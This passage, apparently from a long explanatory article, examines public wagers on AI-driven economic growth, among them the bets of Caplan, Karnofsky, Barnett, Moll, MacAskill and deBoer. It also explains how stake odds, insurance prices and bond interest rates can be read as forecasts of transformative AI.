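- Suppose output grows by 25% a year from 2036 to 2042. That multiplies it by almost five, so Karnofsky wins. But no single year reaches 30%, so Barnett loses.
- Suppose output grows by 35% in 2041 and by 3% in every other year. Barnett wins, but output in 2044 is less than two and a half times its 2024 level, so Karnofsky loses.

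Barnett's bet depends on the peak growth rate, while Karnofsky's depends on total growth. Karnofsky's seems the better test of whether AI will transform the world within twenty years, because seven years of 25% growth would be a major change even if growth never went higher.

The bet is meant to be about AI, but two output thresholds decide the winner, regardless of what causes output to cross them. Karnofsky would win if a nuclear war or pandemic unrelated to AI halved the world economy. He would also win if AI caused a catastrophe, as long as Caplan could still pay him.

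Caplan is the judge, although he has money at stake. He only has to find it "plausible" that output passed one of the thresholds, and he must judge actual production, regardless of official statistics. He has promised to try to count "weird" production too, such as enormous amounts of equipment that AI systems might build in space, which no person buys or sells and no country includes in its GDP. If Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated, Alex Tabarrok is the first choice to name the winner, but no money will change hands.

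This arrangement depends on Caplan's honesty more than most bets do, but he gave GPT-4 a higher grade than Barnett did, even though a high grade was against his interest. A bet on official figures would not depend on his honesty, but the figures might miss an economy in which machines produced mostly for other machines, which might be the kind of outcome Karnofsky has in mind.

### Moll's bet on American growth by 2033

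In a post on the social network X on 14 August 2026, Moll proposed a bet on explosive AI-driven growth, and within two days five people had agreed on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll 2026) sets out the terms. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, and Tom Cohen are betting on fast growth. They win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official figures show that US real GDP per person has risen at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year.

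The whole bet is made up of three bets between pairs of people, each at 4 to 1:

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Doubts it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At a normal 2% a year, US output per person takes about seven years to grow by 15%. The bettors also made sure that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count as a win, by requiring each quarter's figure to exceed the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 100, it would have grown by almost 18% from the bottom, but it wouldn't count because it would be no higher than the old peak.

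Under another clause, only human beings count as people. This protects MacAskill's side of the bet, because if statisticians one day included a billion AI workers in the population, measured output per person could collapse even during an extraordinary boom.

The terms also name the exact data series. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. If MacAskill wins, Moll's money goes to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money aside, so the winners depend on the losers' reputations, as Hanson did with Hallquist.

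A boom in building data centers would be very unlikely to settle this bet by itself. Fifteen percent of the US economy is roughly $4.7 trillion, about seven times the spending the four platform companies had announced. Spending would have to rise by $4.7 trillion in a single year, and by more if many of the chips were imported. For MacAskill's side to win, AI would almost certainly have to be producing a great deal, or building the means to do so, by 2033.

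Moll is betting against a very fast change very soon. He would win even if explosive growth began in 2034, so he doesn't need anything like Hanson's century. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes the scenario he considers most likely, in which GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. In that case, Moll would collect his $10,000 and Caplan would probably lose to both Barnett and Karnofsky, although Moll and Caplan seem at first to be on the same side.

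Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprinted the bet's main terms. The writer, evidently Tabarrok, likes to call a bet a tax on bullshit, but thought both sides of this one were sincere and would side with Moll.

### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

Freddie deBoer's offer to Alexander in February 2026 had the shortest deadline. He wanted to bet $5,000 that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 14, 2029, and he defined normal with seventeen conditions, all of which had to hold. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* has the full list. These are some of them:

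- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are working or looking for work.
- Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its level of February 2026.
- Productivity hasn't grown by more than 8% in any year, or by more than 20% over the three years.
- Employment in professional and business services hasn't fallen by more than 35%.
- The typical wage in computer and mathematical jobs hasn't fallen by more than 60% after inflation.
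- No single official category of occupation has lost half its jobs.

The other conditions cover share prices, inflation, profits, other white-collar jobs and inequality. Most of the limits are so wide that the economy could change enormously and still count as normal. For instance, Amodei had warned of unemployment between 10% and 20%. At 17%, his forecast would have come true, and deBoer's unemployment condition would still hold.

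DeBoer defended the 18% limit on unemployment in a comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy*. He pointed out that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and said it was difficult to choose limits that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't break. That is a good reason for a high unemployment limit, but it doesn't explain the limit on GDP growth, because catastrophes don't make the economy grow by a third in three years. The GDP limit hardly matters anyway, because output could rise by 35% without productivity rising by more than 20% only if Americans worked about 12% more hours.

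The condition about job categories is much riskier for deBoer, and its wording is vague. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 23 broad groups and into more than 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each category, whatever its size, had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years. The chance that at least one would do so is about 2% with 23 groups and about 56% with 830 occupations. One trader on Manifold suggested that interpreters and translators were a likely case. Losing half of all translation jobs would be terrible for translators, but it wouldn't make the whole economy abnormal.

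The economist Arnold Kling also thought deBoer might have been rash to include this condition, and zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, backed deBoer on everything else. Traders on Manifold gave the condition a 71% chance of holding, while giving deBoer a 61% chance of winning on the full list. If those two figures are comparable, the other sixteen conditions together had about an 86% chance of holding, given that this one did. Most of the traders' doubt therefore came from this condition, which had the least to do with the economy as a whole.

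Alexander declined the three-year bet and offered a longer one. In his reply, quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he said he expected AGI in the early 2030s and thought it might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote. According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as typical of people who make extravagant predictions and ask for more time as soon as somebody offers them a bet. The two hadn't agreed on terms when the TBPN interview came out on February 18.

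DeBoer's complaint would be fair against Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who predicted that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. It is less fair to Alexander. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, but he says that at the time he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving that quickly.

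His later forecasts are also consistent with his refusal. In June he gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work less than three years after that. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then the change might come too late for the February 2029 deadline. He could still have won the bet because of a single small occupation, but that would have been a strange way to defend his views on AGI.

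The economy is so far well within deBoer's limits, with unemployment at 4.0%. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of the past decade, but three years of growth at that rate would raise it by only about 8%.

Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning the bet but still thought deBoer was wrong about AI. Kling expected many or all of deBoer's limits to be broken within six or eight years, so a deBoer win in 2029 would do little to settle their disagreement.

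### When both sides could claim to be right

The same trouble could affect all the open bets. Suppose that by 2033 AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, companies use it for a tenth of them, and US output per person grows by 4% a year. Moll and Ho would together collect $60,000. Moll could say that he had been right about growth, while MacAskill could say that the AI he expected had arrived but hadn't spread yet. Hanson, who judges AGI's arrival by the jobs machines actually do, could say that AGI hadn't arrived.

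Alexander gives even odds to a diffusion gap of more than ten years, which makes something like this fairly likely. He started from the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and shortened that to ten because AI has been spreading faster. Caplan may get a similar split result, since he will probably lose his bet on exams while still leading in his bets on growth.

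A conditional bet would deal with this better. Two people could bet on economic growth over the ten years after 2030, and agree to call the bet off if AI can't complete, say, 90% of ordinary freelance projects by 2030. If the bet went ahead, the result would depend on how fast capable AI changes the economy, and nobody could blame slow growth on AI that didn't work. If it was called off, they would still learn that AI was less capable than the optimists expected.

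Other outcomes would be awkward because they fall just short of a threshold. If US output per person grew by 10% a year from 2030 to 2033, it would rise by 46% in four years, and Moll would win despite growth at about five times its usual rate. One trader refused to bet on deBoer's list for a similar reason. DeBoer could win during unprecedented growth, and Alexander could win because one occupation had collapsed in an otherwise ordinary economy.

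In December 2026 the bets stand as follows:

| Bet or offer | Condition | Deadline | Stakes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and a Twitter user | Computer hardware above 5% of the US economy | 2025 | 20 to 1, for $50 | Condition not met, so Hanson won |
| Hanson and Hallquist | Labor's share of US income below 40% | 2025 | $1,200 against $100 | Hanson won; Hallquist couldn't be found |
| Hanson's offer on majors | Computer science and engineering above 15% of US majors | 2025 | 8 to 1 | Condition not met |
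| Hanson's offer on computer science | More than 200,000 US computer science majors | 2025 | 10 to 1 | Condition not met |
| Sanders and Barnett | GWP or world energy use more than 30% above its previous peak in one year | January 1, 2043 | $4,000 against $1,000, invested in shares | Open |
| Caplan and Barnett | GWP more than 30% above its previous peak in one year | January 1, 2043 | $2,000 against $500, invested in shares | Open |
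| Caplan and Karnofsky | GWP at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $5,000 against $1,000 | Open |
| Moll and Ho against MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | US real GDP per person at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | $240,000 against $60,000 | Open |
| DeBoer's offer to Alexander | Any of seventeen conditions for a normal US economy fails | February 14, 2029 | $5,000 | Alexander declined and proposed 2036 instead |

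## What odds, insurance and interest rates reveal

The probability implied by each of these bets is the stake of the person betting that the event will happen, divided by the sum of both stakes. MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, which implies a probability of 10,000/50,000, or 20%. Karnofsky put up $1,000 against Caplan's $5,000, which implies 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

If money is all that matters, Karnofsky should accept those stakes whenever he thinks his chance of winning is above 17%, and Caplan should accept them whenever he thinks Karnofsky's chance is below that. A reader of Bet On It asked whether Karnofsky's own figure was therefore more than one in six but less than one half. Only the lower limit follows, because someone who was 90% sure of winning would still prefer odds of 5 to 1 to even odds.

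### What a dollar is worth afterwards

This calculation assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner whether or not the event happens, which is doubtful for a bet on AI making everybody rich. Suppose a bettor thinks AI-driven growth has a 40% chance, but expects a dollar to be worth only a quarter as much to her if it happens. If she stakes $1 to win $6, her expected gain is 0.4 × 6 × ¼ = 0.6, and her expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. So she should accept only odds of 6 to 1 or better. Those odds imply a probability of 1/7, or about 14%, although she believes it is 40%.

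In general, if *p* is what someone believes and *m* is the value of a dollar after the event compared with its value otherwise, the implied probability at which they break even is:

*q* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

A quarter is a plausible value for *m*. Economists often assume that doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If the world economy quadrupled and Karnofsky's income grew with it, a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to him. If that were the only way he could win, he would need to put his chance of winning at about 44%, rather than 17%, to break even. But he also wins if output halves, and each dollar he won might then be worth twice as much to him, provided that Caplan could still pay.

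The same effect makes doubters willing to offer longer odds. Caplan would have to pay $5,000 only in a world where he might hardly miss it, or in a disaster. So two people who both put the probability at 40% could agree on odds that imply 14%, and an onlooker would think that neither expected much from AI.

Caplan and Barnett linked their stakes to share prices, which may correct for this. If explosive growth made shares worth four times as much as they would be otherwise, Barnett would win four times as much in the world where each dollar is worth a quarter as much. The 20% implied by his stakes would then be a fair guide again. But shares might not rise that much, for reasons discussed below with interest rates.

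Inflation doesn't change the probability that a bet implies if the loser pays at the end. At 3% a year, a fixed $1,000 loses about 45% of its value in twenty years, but both stakes shrink together. The implied probability changes only if one side pays in advance, as Barnett did for the exam bet. Caplan and Karnofsky will adjust for inflation. If AI makes manufactured goods almost free while anything people do by hand stays expensive, as one of Caplan's readers suggested, the size of that adjustment will depend on which goods the statisticians count.

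### Waiting, not paying and losing face

The odds on long-term bets are less reliable when bettors have to set money aside until the outcome is known. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, the economist Basil Halperin gave the example of prediction markets on presidential elections, which four years ahead often give far too high odds to people who will never win. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if such a candidate wins costs 5 cents. Betting against the candidate takes 95 cents and returns $1 after four years, or about 1.3% a year. Two-year US government bonds now pay 4.86%, so hardly anyone bothers to correct the price. This error makes unlikely events look more likely than traders think they are, the opposite of the error in bets on growth.

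Private bettors usually avoid this by not setting any money aside, but then the loser may not pay. Someone might bet on growth at 4 to 1 but think there is a one in four chance that the opponent will vanish, as Hallquist did. The bet is then worth taking only if the chance of growth is at least 25%, instead of 20%.

Reputation can also affect which bets people accept. A well-known economist can easily afford to lose $500, but a record of never having lost a bet is harder to replace. He might refuse a fair bet to protect that record, or accept a poor bet for the publicity. Remmelt kept his word on the AI crash bet even after lowering his estimate, so its stakes no longer reflected what he believed.

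### When someone refuses a bet

Refusing a bet mostly shows that the person disliked the terms. DeBoer took Alexander's refusal of a three-year bet as a sign that he didn't believe his own predictions, but Alexander disliked the deadline. The woman who puts the chance at 40% should turn down odds of 4 to 1, yet someone applying the simple formula to her refusal would conclude that she puts it below 20%.

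People who expect AI to kill everyone have even less reason to accept an ordinary bet, since they would never collect. They could ask for the money now and promise to repay it with interest if the world is still here in ten years. Someone who turned down generous terms of that kind too, and couldn't name any that would do, would be giving much better evidence of not believing it. (Some people just don't like gambling, or haven't got the money.)

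### Hanson's insurance against robots

Insurance is a bet that people have a reason to make even if they don't care about being right. In 2023, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed a way of insuring workers against machines suddenly taking most jobs, which he called the most obviously helpful response to advanced AI. Most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, so they could be destitute if it happened. The plan works like this, with made-up prices:

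1. Define the event. Hanson suggested that labor force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, by some fixed date.
2. Take a broad mix of shares, bonds and property from around the world, which should keep much of its value either way. Say one unit costs $100.
3. Split each unit into two certificates. One turns into the unit if the event happens by the date, and the other turns into it if the event doesn't happen. Whoever holds both is certain to get the unit, so the two prices must add up to $100.
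4. Sell the first certificate to workers, perhaps for $3, and the second to investors for $97. If nothing happens, the investors have earned a little extra.
5. Divide the price of the workers' certificate by the price of the whole unit. Here that gives a 3% chance.

With certificates for several dates, the prices would also show when traders expected the event. If the certificate for 2035 cost $1 and the one for 2045 cost $3, traders would be putting the chance of the event happening between those dates at about 2%. As a date approached, workers would switch to certificates for later dates. If the event started to look likely, their certificates would rise in price, and the first people to lose their jobs could sell some to live on.

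The definition excludes slower transitions. Participation is about 62% now. If it fell steadily to 10%, the drop from 35% to 10% would take less than ten years only if the whole fall took less than about 21. If the whole fall took 25 years, most people would end up without work and the policy would pay them nothing. Hanson wanted to cover a sudden change, but people who expect a slow takeoff might want a different policy.

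Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk of losing the job would cost about 1% of the wage, or $300 a year. At a fair price, $300 buys a payment of $30,000, which replaces only one year's wages, even though the job is permanently lost. Replacing twenty years of wages would cost $6,000 a year. But if the economy started doubling every few months, as he expects it might, $30,000 in shares could soon be worth much more.

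Hanson thinks the insurance plan makes sense whatever the risk, because a smaller risk makes the insurance cheaper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson answered that society would worsen less if more people were insured.

**Why the price could be too high.** Hanson wanted the price ratio to warn everyone of the odds, but it equals the probability only if a unit is worth the same to traders in both cases. A worker who has just lost her job needs money badly. If a dollar is then worth four times as much to her, *m* is 4 instead of ¼, and she will pay well over the odds, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected losses. These are the probabilities that an onlooker would infer at the break-even price:

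| What the person believes | Dollar worth a quarter as much after the event | Worth the same | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 14% | 40% | 73% |

A bet between two people who expect to get rich could imply a probability of 1%, and an insurance policy sold to a worried worker could imply 17%, even if everyone involved believed it was 5%. The price of the policy would also depend on the seller. Rich investors who expected to profit from robots should be willing to sell the insurance cheaply, and enough of them would bring the price down.

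Nobody has built this market. Hanson wrote that he had known many people who were very worried about AI but hadn't persuaded any of them to try. People seldom insure against risks that seem remote, and he thought regulations might prevent anyone from selling such certificates to workers. He suggested that technology companies buy them for their employees, or cities for their residents. The delay probably discourages workers too, since they would have to pay every year for a payout that might never come, and many would expect the government to step in anyway.

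### Interest rates as a forecast

In the same post, Hanson said he was pretty sure that most investors saw the risk as remote. He had no market price to support this, but in January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, had pointed to low interest rates in the bond market. They argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that these rates showed that investors didn't expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years. By transformative AI they meant AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. They don't belong to Hanson's group. They allowed that investors might be wrong, but called their argument the best outside view available on AI timelines.

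It starts from the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save, and would rather borrow and spend some of it now. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. The standard formula is:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and *g* is the expected growth rate. *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time, and when it is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value to them of an extra dollar. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, the interest rate is 3% if people expect 2% growth, and 31% if they are certain of 30% growth. At the end of 2022, the real rate on a 30-year US government bond was 1.6%.

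Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so Chow and colleagues also modeled a forecast in which the annual chance of transformative AI rises from 2% to 4% over thirty years. This raised the 30-year rate from 2.8% to 5.9%. A 50% chance within five years raised the rate by 13 points. Rates in their data had never been above 5%, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines.

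Smaller chances are much harder to detect in interest rates. In the same model, a 10% chance by 2043 adds only half a point. Suppose there is a 20% chance that money paid in thirty years will be worthless to investors, because they will be dead or will already have everything they want. They will pay 20% less for a thirty-year bond, but spread over its term, that discount adds only about three quarters of a point to the annual rate. On a ten-year bond, the same chance adds about 2.3 points. Interest rates are therefore good evidence against a high chance of transformation within ten years, but poor evidence against a modest chance within thirty.

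Other writers pushed the argument too far. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI within twenty years. A one-year loan ends long before 2043, so its rate is almost no evidence about whether AGI will arrive by then.

Chow and colleagues chose interest rates over share prices because a fear of extinction lowers share prices while hopes of growth may raise them. In their 2023 academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they add that even good news could lower share prices. Profits would be larger, but with high interest rates investors would pay less today for future profits. So Barnett can't be sure that explosive growth would make his share-linked winnings large.

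### Do investors think about AI at all?

One reader of the original post doubted that traders had assigned any probability to transformative AI. If they never think about it, the reader argued, their prices can't contain information about it. Others replied that people have a strong incentive to look for whatever the market is ignoring. Chow and colleagues estimated that if rates ought to be three percentage points higher, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. They advised believers in short timelines to bet on rising rates, and mentioned that Christiano had said he was doing so.

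But this bet is hard to profit from. Rates might not move for years, and if they rise only just before AI makes everyone rich or kills them, the winnings are worth little. Borrowing avoids having to wait for the market. If there is a 50% chance of extinction next year, someone who borrows $10 at no interest will repay $5 on average. Yet few people can borrow enough to move the world's interest rates. A comment under *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the post, adds that nobody pays analysts to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their money now.

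The claim that investors ignore AI has become much less plausible since then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debate with Halperin inspired the post, started a hedge fund based on his expectations of AI, and Halperin said in 2025 that it reportedly held $1.5 billion. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It examines interest rates on US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The rates moved more around these releases than around randomly chosen dates, especially for the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

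The rates fell by more than a tenth of a point for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks, which is a problem for the simple argument. In the standard model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi call the required changes in expectations surprisingly large, and consider other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to do worse, and so save more. Or rich people, who save a large part of what they gain, might put some of their new wealth into bonds.

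Economic theory also allows for fast growth with low interest rates. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that a race to build up wealth before AI arrives could push rates up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods that people badly want, such as a drug that adds decades of healthy life, they might value a future dollar as much as ever and keep saving.

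Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality. They argued that the rich have most influence on interest rates, and that an economy can't grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. That answer seems good for 30% growth but weaker for 11%. In their academic version, they also used inflation-linked bonds, and forecasts from 89 countries, to show that expecting faster growth tends to raise long-term real rates. But all of that evidence comes from ordinary growth rather than growth caused by AI.

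### Rates in 2026

Real rates have risen since the original post. The ten-year and 30-year rates were both 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 30-year rate reached 3.02% in August 2026, according to Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, and was about 2.95% in late September. The ten-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*. If AI were the only cause, the rise in the 30-year rate would imply about a one-in-three chance that money becomes worthless to investors within thirty years.

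AI is almost certainly not the only cause of the rise in bond yields. Robertson (2026) points out in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that governments and AI companies are both borrowing heavily. Borrowing billions for data centers pushes rates up whether or not anyone expects explosive economic growth. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). But a boom like that of the late 1990s, with growth far below 30%, would also fit that description.

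Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate that the real interest rate investors expect in the long run has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the days around AI releases, that expected rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounts for only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Investors may revise their views of AI gradually between releases, which this method would miss.

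Halperin still makes a narrower version of the argument. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he said interest rates were still far from where they would be if markets expected 30% growth soon. But he thought an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in rates, and he considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the long run. Current rates therefore support Moll and Caplan, who are betting against extreme growth by particular dates. They are much weaker support for Hanson's original estimate of 2150, because a 30-year bond bought today matures in 2056.
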